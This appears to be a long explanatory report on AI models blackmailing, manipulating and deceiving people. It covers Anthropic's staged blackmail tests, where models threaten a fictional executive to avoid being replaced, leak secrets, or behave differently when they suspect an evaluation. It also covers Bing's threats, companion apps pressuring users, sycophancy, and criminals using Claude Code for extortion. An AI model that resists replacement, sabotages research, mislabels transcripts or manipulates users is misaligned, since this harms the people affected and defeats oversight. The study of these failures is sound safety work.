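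Anthropic wrote the emails so that honest alternatives would look hopeless. In them, employees have already tried to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive and the board can't be reached, and Kyle's possible successors agree with him. Models were left to choose between failing and doing harm, and their misbehaviour was limited to a single act that the researchers could count and compare across models.

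In a first demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 controlled a desktop computer, clicked through a mock inbox and sent Kyle a message that hinted at what it had read. This method was too cumbersome for hundreds of runs, so in the main study the researchers supplied the emails as text. They told each model to think through its next steps before acting, and ran each of the 16 models 100 times. Another Claude model classified which transcripts contained blackmail, with help from a search for certain phrases.

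### The 84% and 96% figures

Claude Opus 4 has two reported blackmail rates that are easy to confuse. One of them, 84%, comes from the system card, the safety report that Anthropic released with the model in May 2025. According to the passage Willison quotes, an engineer is replacing the model in that test, and the system prompt tells the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The emails state that the new system shares the model's values and is more capable. Opus 4 still attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, and did so more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

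The 96% figure comes from the later study of 16 models, in which Opus 4 had an explicit goal and was about to be replaced by a system with the opposite goal, giving it two reasons to resist. The researchers also ran a version closer to the system card's test, with no explicit goal and a new system described as having the same priorities as Opus 4. In that version, Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs, which is close to the system card's result.

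Both figures come from a scenario whose prompts Anthropic's researchers had repeatedly revised to make Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4 misbehave more often. They did not adjust the prompts for other companies' models, yet several of those models blackmailed Kyle nearly as often as Opus 4 did.

### Changing the motive

Anthropic then tested the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals separately. To test goal conflict alone, it looked at leaking rather than blackmail. Alex receives a request for confidential defence blueprints, supposedly from a rival company, while other emails guarantee that nobody will replace Alex. The table gives the results for 12 of the 16 models.

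| Model | Blackmail: replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaking: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% | 42% |
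| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

Without the goal, some models' blackmail rates fell sharply. GPT-4.1's dropped from 80% to zero, while Opus 4's barely changed. When Opus 4 and others blackmailed Kyle with no goal to defend, they assumed in some runs that the company would suffer without them. In others, they distrusted the description of the new system or simply asserted that self-preservation mattered. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the behaviour came from a drive to keep running and how much from bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

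The last column measures leaking, so it can't show that a goal conflict alone leads to blackmail. It does show that a model's behavior in one scenario is a poor guide to its behavior in another. Qwen rarely blackmailed anyone but leaked the blueprints in three runs out of four. The models also had no proof that the request came from the rival, so a fraudster might exploit the same weakness.

When the researchers removed both motives, no model blackmailed Kyle, even after reading about his affair. A model leaked information in only one run of the control test.

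The blackmail rates leave out some of the harm. In one run, Sonnet 3.6 impersonated an automated security system and wrote to Kyle's wife about the affair. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told the entire company. Neither act counts as blackmail, but both would hurt a real person in Kyle's position at least as much as a threat.

### What instructions do

Explicit prohibitions reduced blackmail and leaking but did not eliminate them. Anthropic added a rule to the system prompt against using personal affairs as leverage, along with rules on human safety and confidentiality. Opus 4's blackmail rate then fell from 96% to 37%. In a version with both motives, its rate of leaking fell from 96% to 75%.

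Permission has the opposite effect, at least on some small models. Independent researchers ran the scenario on seven models that anyone can download and reported the results in an online forum post that has not been formally reviewed. Google's Gemma 3 12B blackmailed Kyle in 28% of runs, Mistral's Ministral 8B in 18% and Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 70B in 3%. Three of the seven never blackmailed him. The researchers then added a few lines that allowed any strategy, including the use of personal information. Gemma's rate rose to 61% and Ministral's to 68%, while the three that had never blackmailed him stayed at 0–1%.

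Ministral's reasoning mentioned the affair as possible leverage in 99 of its 100 ordinary runs, but it acted on the idea in only 18. The count of 99 is approximate because the researchers searched for keywords. It still suggests that the small model usually noticed the option, and that the added lines changed whether the model took it. The added lines also make it harder to tell who chose the harm, as does the dating company's order that its agent keep members whatever it takes.

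*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* tested whether the prospect of an audit reduces harmful behaviour. The system prompts gave Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 a probability of an audit, from zero to 95%. As the stated probability rose, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. Warnings that the engineering team would lose their jobs, or that the company would deactivate other agents, made no consistent difference. The audit figure may work as a deterrent, or it may only indicate that the company disapproves of the behaviour.

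### The dispute over realism

Fortune (2025) called the system card's test "fictional and highly contrived". Anthropic concedes much of this. Its prompts put the affair, the deadline and the replacement close together, and it acknowledges that this may have pushed a model to treat every detail as something it was meant to use. In a real workplace, a model would have more alternatives and see many more irrelevant emails.

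Critics on an online forum went further, arguing that these emails read like the opening of a story in which a machine turns on the people about to switch it off, and that the model may have been continuing the story in the expected way. One critic complained that the researchers had never named a real situation in which a model would receive such messages. Another doubted that the blackmail was clearly wrong, since the prompt had put American interests at stake.

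A member of Anthropic's team replied in the same forum that the study claimed only to show that models do serious harm nobody requested in at least one situation. On this view, the result still matters if the model took the scenario for fiction, because developers want a model that won't blackmail people even when the context suggests that role. The objection about American interests doesn't apply to the version without a goal conflict, in which the model had nothing to protect except its own operation.

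The critic who had asked for a real situation tried to write one, in which a firm with professional, sensible staff switches a product from Claude Opus 4 to an OpenAI model. Opus 4 blackmailed someone in only 1 of 30 runs, but it tried to obstruct the switch in about half of them, often by telling other employees about the affair. The critic then deleted a line of the system prompt that told the model to consider what the situation meant for its goals. In ten runs of one variant, the obstruction and the talk of survival disappeared. Deleting the same line from Anthropic's original scenario did not stop the blackmail.

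These samples are small and informal, but they are the most useful evidence in the dispute. They suggest that the very high blackmail rates depend on how Anthropic staged the scenario, and that a more believable office scenario still produced some scheming. Anthropic's tests still show that a model can choose blackmail, despite the criticism. The 96% figure is not a valid estimate of what Opus 4 would do in a real company, and Anthropic never presented it as one.

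### Proposed causes

Anthropic's later explanation is close to what the critics had suspected. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tool use. That training gave the models too little guidance when they worked as agents. The researchers think the models fell back on what they had learned from predicting text, including science fiction about dangerous machines, and treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story.

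Two results support this account. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though a different character had taken over. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, even though the researchers had not written the stories to address blackmail. In one experiment, training on a large set of these stories and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

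The researchers also compared ways of training the behaviour away. Before this training, Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour was 22% across three tests that gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained why the AI resisted, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples lowered the rate just as much, even though in these a human user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice.

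These are a company's reports about its own models. They are informative about Claude, but other developers' models may have blackmailed Kyle for different reasons.

Researchers have also studied activity inside a model. For Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and identified the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. When an early version of the model played Alex, the pattern for desperation grew much stronger as the model reasoned about the minutes remaining and decided on blackmail.

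The researchers artificially strengthened the pattern to test whether it contributed to the decision. The early version blackmailed someone in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. More "desperation" raised that rate, and more "calm" lowered it. Strong "anger" led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat. The patterns are measurable states that affect what the model writes, but these results don't imply that it feels anything. The researchers suggest that developers might monitor the patterns for early warning.

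*Gemotions*, an informal replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, provides weaker evidence of the same pattern. The model chose blackmail in 86% of runs without interference, 89% with added desperation and 82% with added calm. With a hundred runs per condition, differences of three or four points could easily be due to chance.

### Why newer models score near zero

By 2026, some developers' models had almost stopped blackmailing Kyle. The Next Web (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on its evaluation. The independent researchers who had tested small models later extended their work to 22 models, again in a forum post. They found blackmail rates of at most 1% for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, even when the prompt said no human would review the model's actions. Their results agree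 with Anthropic's, so the company's scores are less likely to reflect a favourable test.

The change did not extend to every developer's models. In tests described in the same post, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed Kyle in 95% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 94%. An explicit safety instruction reduced DeepSeek's rate only to 73%.

The low scores could mean that the models have become safer, that they have learned this test, or that they recognise when they are being tested. The evidence differs from model to model.

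Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released Claude models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, so familiarity with the test is a real concern for these two. Sonnet 4.5 then scored near zero on the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. A model can therefore pass because its developer fixed only the symptom. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without removing much of it.

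The developers trained later Claude models on material that looked nothing like the test, so those models' low scores are better evidence of a general improvement. The models could still have learned about the scenario from the internet, where people have discussed it widely since 2025. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem in most of their experiments by using models whose initial training predated the scenario's publication. But exposure alone doesn't seem to make a model refuse to blackmail, because if it did, Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably have scored lower.

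Evaluation awareness is harder to rule out. In its 2025 study, Anthropic asked Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. In 500 runs, the model called the situation real in 21.4% and a test in 64.8%, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs it called real (about 59 of 107) and 6.5% of those it called a test (about 21 of 324).

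Opus 4 may have behaved well because it thought researchers were watching. But the researchers did not randomly assign whether the model judged the scenario to be a test, so something else may have produced both that judgement and the restraint. For example, in runs where the model examined the emails sceptically, it might have been more likely both to notice the staging and to reject blackmail. Anthropic also warns that what a model writes about its situation may differ from what drives its behaviour.

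*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* gives a reason to doubt that Opus 4 holds back because it believes it is being tested. When the prompt stated that the scenario was an evaluation, Opus 4's behaviour hardly changed. DeepSeek-R1 misbehaved somewhat less, and Sonnet 4 improved as much as it did when warned that an audit was likely. Being told about a test may affect a model differently from working it out, but if belief in a test restrained Opus 4, the announcement would probably have had some effect.

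*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct experiment, which suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in an evaluation. The model's blackmail rate on the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%, so some of its good behaviour depended on those representations. Sonnet 4 had scored 79%, so awareness of being evaluated is unlikely to explain most of the difference between the two models. That conclusion would be weaker if the suppression had removed only part of what the model recognised.

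Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour either. In a different scenario from the same report, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a research project in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned that it might be in an evaluation, and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't.

The newer Claude models are probably less inclined to blackmail in situations like Kyle's. The same may be true of the GPT models, though OpenAI's training is less documented here. The size of the improvement is uncertain. Even taken at face value, a score of zero in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

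### The failures that replaced blackmail

To find serious misbehaviour in the models of 2026, researchers had to look beyond the original blackmail scenario. In new simulations, Lynch and colleagues found models secretly altering research they objected to, helping a company founder hide a suspicious payment, knowingly mislabelling other models' transcripts, and coaching an employee to disclose confidential information. In another run, Gemini 3.1 Pro helped a user blackmail a fellow board member by finding a confidential personnel file. The original scenario had not tested whether models would help a user in this way.

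The researchers found these failures by trying many scenarios, changing the promising ones and reading the transcripts. They then ran each of the main agent scenarios 20 times per model. They warn against using the results to rank models, because they developed each scenario against particular models. A model may look safe only because nobody searched for the version of a scenario that would have made it fail. The same caution applies to the 2025 blackmail rates, which came from a search focused on two Claude models.

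They also chose their main examples from runs in which the model did not mention a test, though they accept that a model can recognise a test without saying so. They propose that developers share a fixed set of scenarios that is not tuned to any particular model. This would make comparisons fairer, but developers could then train on the shared set, as Anthropic did on situations similar to its own test scenarios.

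### A real victim, real secrets and many targets

No simulation has tested what happens after the threat. Kyle is fictional, and the researchers counted an attempt as blackmail whether or not a real person in his position would have given in. That person might cancel the wipe, but he might equally tell his wife himself, show the message to a lawyer, or ask a technician to cut off the agent's email. Researchers can't ethically find out by threatening an unsuspecting person with a real secret, so the effectiveness of blackmail by a model, unlike that of persuasion, is unknown.

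The secrets were also artificial. Anthropic put clear evidence of an affair in a small set of emails, so the models did not have to find it among years of unrelated messages. In a real mailbox, an agent might miss an affair or mistake a friendship for one. A false accusation could still frighten someone, but it would be easier to resist.

No one has used this scenario to study blackmail repeated over many people. It gives the agent a target, leverage and a working email account, all of which a large operation has to obtain for itself. The agent makes one demand of one man, and it benefits if he leaves it running. Unlike criminals who extort strangers, it doesn't have to move money or keep track of who has paid.

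Unprompted blackmail could also become common without any agent running a campaign, if the same model worked in many offices. Suppose a model runs in a million offices, and each year one in ten thousand of them gives it both a motive and a secret. That makes 100 situations a year. A model that behaved as Opus 4 did in Anthropic's test would make about 96 threats, and one with a 1% blackmail rate would make about one. Researchers have measured blackmail rates in staged tests, but the one-in-ten-thousand figure is invented. In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such case outside a test. An agent has since publicly attacked a volunteer who maintains the programming library matplotlib, but nobody has counted how many agents had a similar opportunity and did not take it.

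## Chatbots that pressure their own users

Kyle was fictional, but chatbots on the market have also pressured real people, though their makers had no plan to attack anyone. The early cases were crude and public, but later ones are less obvious, and researchers have had to search for them.

### Bing in February 2023

In early February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of testers access to an OpenAI-powered chatbot in its search engine, Bing. One tester was the technology columnist Kevin Roose. In The New York Times' *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), he writes that the chatbot, which called itself Sydney, declared "out of nowhere" that it loved him, then tried to convince him that he was unhappy in his marriage and should leave his wife.

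Other testers received threats. Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023) describes how Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, got the chatbot to reveal what looked like its confidential rules. When he asked what it thought of him, it called him "a threat to my security and privacy" (The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*). In a long conversation with Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press, quoted by BigDATAwire (2023), the chatbot denied its publicised mistakes, threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods about it, and claimed to have evidence linking him to a 1990s murder.

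The threat to O'Brien came close to blackmail, but the chatbot presumably had no such evidence. It also couldn't have carried out the threat, because it was a search tool that could write only to its user. An agent with an email account could have sent the accusation to O'Brien's editor.

Nobody had asked for this behaviour, although von Hagen was deliberately testing the chatbot's limits. The exchanges became famous because they were strange, and without a count of ordinary conversations we can't estimate how often Bing behaved this way.

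### Goodbyes in companion apps

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. Most make money from subscriptions, paid extras or advertising, so the companies behind them have a reason to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to end a conversation.

In three sets of real conversations with chatbots, people said goodbye in 12% to 23% of the conversations, and were more likely to do so in longer ones.

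The researchers then sent 200 farewells to each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and sent a goodbye picked at random from a list. Two of the researchers independently judged whether the reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The paper calls these "real farewells", although the user was simulated.

PolyBuzz's companions pressured users in 59% of their replies to goodbyes, Talkie's in 57%, Replika's in 31%, Character.ai's in 26.5% and Chai's in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The paper's main figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. If people who use the five apps say goodbye as often as those in the earlier datasets, roughly 4–9% of conversations would include a reply that pressures the user.

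To test whether the pressure works, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot running on GPT-4. Participants then said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five pressuring replies taken from the apps. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

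| Reply to the goodbye | Share of pressuring replies in the apps | Average time stayed afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Claims to need the user or to be hurt | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
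| Acts out holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Carries on as if the user had not said goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the neutral goodbye. The hint worked best. People who received it sent an average of 3.6 further messages, compared with 0.2 after the neutral goodbye, and stayed about 80 seconds longer. The paper's claim that pressure raised engagement "by up to 14×" is based on the message counts.

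Some of this gain may come from ordinary turn-taking. The neutral reply closed the conversation, whereas a companion that mentions "one more thing" invites the user to ask what it is. A control reply with a harmless question would have helped separate the effect of manipulation from users' habit of answering.

Greater enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity by 15–18 points on a 100-point scale but left enjoyment unchanged. It worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. Anger explained some of the extra messages in the first experiment, and many people wrote back out of politeness. In three-quarters of 250 conversations where someone replied to the pressure, the person said again that they were leaving.

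Clinging or restraining replies made people want to quit (last column of the table). The hint did not, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that chose its replies by time spent and customers lost would therefore drop the most offensive tactics but keep using the hint, since it was the most effective.

Jessie was a stranger to the participants, which may be why guilt had no measurable effect on how long they stayed. Someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for a year might respond differently to hearing that it needs them.

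### How approval produces flattery

A chatbot can also mislead people by agreeing with them. This is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate.

This behavior can arise from a common training stage called reinforcement learning. The developer has the model write replies, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot whether Paul is selfish for refusing to sell the house. One reply says yes, and another suggests that he may still be grieving. If Ruth and other users more often give a thumbs-up to replies that take their side, and the developer uses those ratings as part of the score, the model will learn to take the user's side, even if nobody at the company wants it to flatter people.

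OpenAI described behaviour close to pressuring users in an update to GPT-4o that it withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it finished releasing the update on 25 April and began reversing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) reports that it also supported delusions.

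The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training score. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Because the company had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's checks before release had looked good. Users in a small trial liked the new version, as one would expect with a model that flatters them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model anyway. It later called this the wrong decision, promised to add such tests, and said it would treat problems with behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release.

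### A million and a half conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often a chatbot leads people astray in normal use, which the GPT-4o episode doesn't show. They studied about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic.

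The researchers looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", meaning features of a conversation that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their own value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a moderate case of distorted beliefs, Claude might have endorsed a questionable idea. In a severe case, it confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information.

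Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software.

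Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day and Claude's rate of severe reality distortion, 0.076%. Even at that low rate, it would still have 76,000 such conversations a day. This is a count of conversations, not people, and one person with a persistent delusion could account for many of them. It also includes conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, whether or not they did. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, which would be 48,000 a day on the same assumptions.

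These numbers are less exact than they look. The researchers report that over 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale this counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Small errors also matter more when events are this rare. If Opus wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The numbers could also be too low, because the researchers could see only one conversation at a time and would have missed a belief that grew over several weeks or a regret that the user never mentioned to Claude.

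The summaries of the conversations are more informative than the rates. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them, and Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof. The suspicions grew over dozens of exchanges. Claude most often distorted users' beliefs by flattering them and agreeing, and it rarely made things up outright.

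In another group, users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word. Claude also told them when to send the messages and, in some cases, provided manipulative tactics. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. The recipients may never have known that a model was involved, and the study has no data on how the messages affected them.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, often with regret. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. A developer that relied on thumbs-up ratings would therefore miss these cases.

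Rather than use raw ratings, many developers train a preference model, a second program that learns to predict which replies people prefer and scores the main model's replies. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had it score up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. The replies it scored highest were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random, so this preference model did not make the problem noticeably worse but did little to correct it.

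### Lawsuits by families, users and states

Some families say conversations like these ended in death. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him instructions.

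OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company blames misuse that broke its terms of service. OpenAI also claims that he had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT, and that the complaint quotes his chats selectively. The chat logs OpenAI cites are sealed, so outsiders can't check either account against them.

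At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered this case to be coordinated with others against OpenAI. There are 13 cases according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), and 12 according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). Coordination means that one court will handle the cases together because they raise common questions. The judge has not ruled on whether the allegations are true.

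IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three more suits, from the organisation Tech Justice Law, that followed in October 2026. Two users allege that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis. The third suit concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide. It alleges that ChatGPT, without prompting, led him into conversations that convinced him that death was freedom. This would differ from sycophancy, because the chatbot would have introduced the idea.

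In the same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that these suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they should not count as eight independent investigations. Florida had sued in June and later asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Reports on these cases mention no ruling on whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths or delusions.

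The Claude study and OpenAI's account of GPT-4o make it plausible that a chatbot could strengthen a delusion. They can't establish what happened to a particular person, who may have turned to the chatbot because they were already ill. The full logs, medical records and testimony might help a court decide, but if a case settles, the public may never see them.

### Whether the model is manipulating anyone

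De Freitas and colleagues don't know why the companion apps' chatbots pressure users. A company may have instructed its chatbot to keep people talking, or the behaviour may have emerged from training. Some of the apps also let users create characters, so a possessive reply may belong to a role that another user wrote. Pleading with someone to stay is manipulative in any of these cases. But if the company ordered it, the company chose the manipulation and the model carried it out, as in the Elena fraud, whereas if nobody asked for it, it is closer to unprompted action, like Bing's threats. The companies could test whether their instructions cause the behaviour by running the same model with and without them.

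Sycophancy fits the idea of manipulation less well, because a sycophantic chatbot isn't steering its user toward a particular outcome. When Ruth manipulates Paul, she is trying to get him to sell the house. A sycophantic chatbot would tell Ruth that Paul was selfish and, an hour later, tell Paul that Ruth was greedy. Anthropic also argues that Claude's users "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask for the verdicts and scripts they receive.

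That fairly describes how most of these conversations begin, but it comes from the company whose product gave the answers, and it doesn't settle who is responsible. Someone who fears they are losing their mind and asks for an honest opinion has not agreed to have a delusion confirmed. The answers may weaken their judgement even though the model had no plan to do so. The developer can also notice the pattern more easily than the user, because it can study a million conversations and the user sees only their own.

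How the behaviour arose may also matter in law. The EU bans manipulation that is purposeful and harmful, so a company that makes companion chatbots could argue that none of its staff designed the pleading and that 80 extra seconds of chat hurt no one. The first claim becomes harder to believe if the company learns what its chatbot does when people say goodbye and leaves it unchanged.

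## Criminal cases of impersonation and extortion with models

Unlike most users of companion apps, victims of fraud usually don't know when they are talking to a program. In the cases below, a person chose to deceive or threaten others and used a model for part of the work.

### How cases come to light

AI companies monitor their own services, close the accounts of people who misuse them, and publish some of what they find, but others often notice the misuse first. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a scam network in Cambodia that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Police mostly learn of cases from victims, and security firms from clients who have been hacked.

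Most details of the cases below come only from the developers, whose reports mention closed accounts and information shared with authorities but no convictions. A developer can read the criminal's instructions and drafts but usually can't tell whether the victim paid, and victims who know what they lost rarely know whether a model wrote the messages. A police investigation could connect the two kinds of evidence, and a trial would test them.

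### Seventeen organisations in a month

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the best-known extortion case. A criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic says this potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. This was blackmail in the sense used here because the criminal threatened disclosure, rather than locking the victims' files as a traditional ransomware gang would.

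The operation had most of the steps of the Elena fraud. Claude Code scanned thousands of internet-facing systems to find vulnerable targets. The criminal posed to the model as an authorised security tester, but did not need to impersonate anyone to the victims. Claude Code then helped with the break-ins and copied bank details, patient records and a defence contractor's restricted documents.

Stolen files give a blackmailer little leverage until someone finds what the victim fears being exposed, and Claude Code did this sorting. It also drew up plans for profiting from each victim, which included extorting the organisation, selling the data, and extorting individuals named in it. It worked out how much to demand from the victims' financial records, then wrote extortion notes that mentioned exact sums, staff numbers and the regulations that would apply to a leak. In the simulated tests, researchers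 had put Kyle's affair in a small set of emails, whereas here the model picked out damaging material from large collections of real files, although a person had instructed it to.

The notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, according to the detailed account. Anthropic's summary says some demands exceeded $500,000, and the company doesn't explain the difference. It also doesn't say whether anyone paid, so the case doesn't show how well a model's threats work. The notes printed in the report are simulated examples, so outsiders can't judge the originals.

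The criminal chose to commit extortion and gave Claude standing instructions on which methods to prefer. Anthropic says that Claude made tactical and strategic decisions within those instructions, such as which data to take and how to word the demands. Anthropic concludes that one person with AI can have the impact of a criminal team. That is plausible given the amount of work involved, but nobody has measured what this person could have done without the model.

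### Later pay-or-leak groups

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes similar cases among the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted stolen material on a public website to pressure the provider to pay.

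Another affiliate broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It also copied login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Breaking into one supplier can therefore give criminals leverage over hundreds of organisations.

A separate Russian-speaking criminal stole about 26 gigabytes from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million, either from the victim or from buyers on criminal forums. Anthropic reports no payment.

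The company found that, across its cyber cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. The models mostly did the technical work of breaking into systems and collecting data. Automation saves the most labour on this work, because a person can write a ransom note in an hour but might need weeks to search a terabyte of files. Better writing would add little to a threat when the victim can already see that the criminal has the data.

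Some of these criminals also avoided paying for their models. One stole a victim's access to an AI service and ran further attacks through it for about three weeks, at the victim's expense. Estimates of what automation costs a criminal, like those in the phishing trials, can be too high when someone else pays.

### From drafting replies to running the conversation

The romance scams show a shift from using models to help draft messages to delegating the replies to them. In 2025, Anthropic found a bot on the messaging service Telegram that offered romance scammers replies from several models. It advertised Claude as the "high EQ model", meaning the one with the most emotional intelligence. The bot had more than 10,000 users a month, but Anthropic does not say how many people those users deceived.

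A China-based studio advertised that all the members of its more than 20 dating apps were human, but Claude was holding conversations with users. By Anthropic's count, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026.

That is nearly 170,000 messages a day. Assuming a typist could send one every 30 seconds, they would send 1,200 in a ten-hour day. Without the model, the studio would have needed about 140 typists working every day.

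The studio still hired real gig workers, who were behind about one profile in four. They made live video calls and followed users on social media, which reassured users that the app was genuine. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for these workers to choose from. An image model supplied profile pictures. None of the scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed had reported a model running the whole trust-building stage. The dating apps came close, using people where text wasn't enough.

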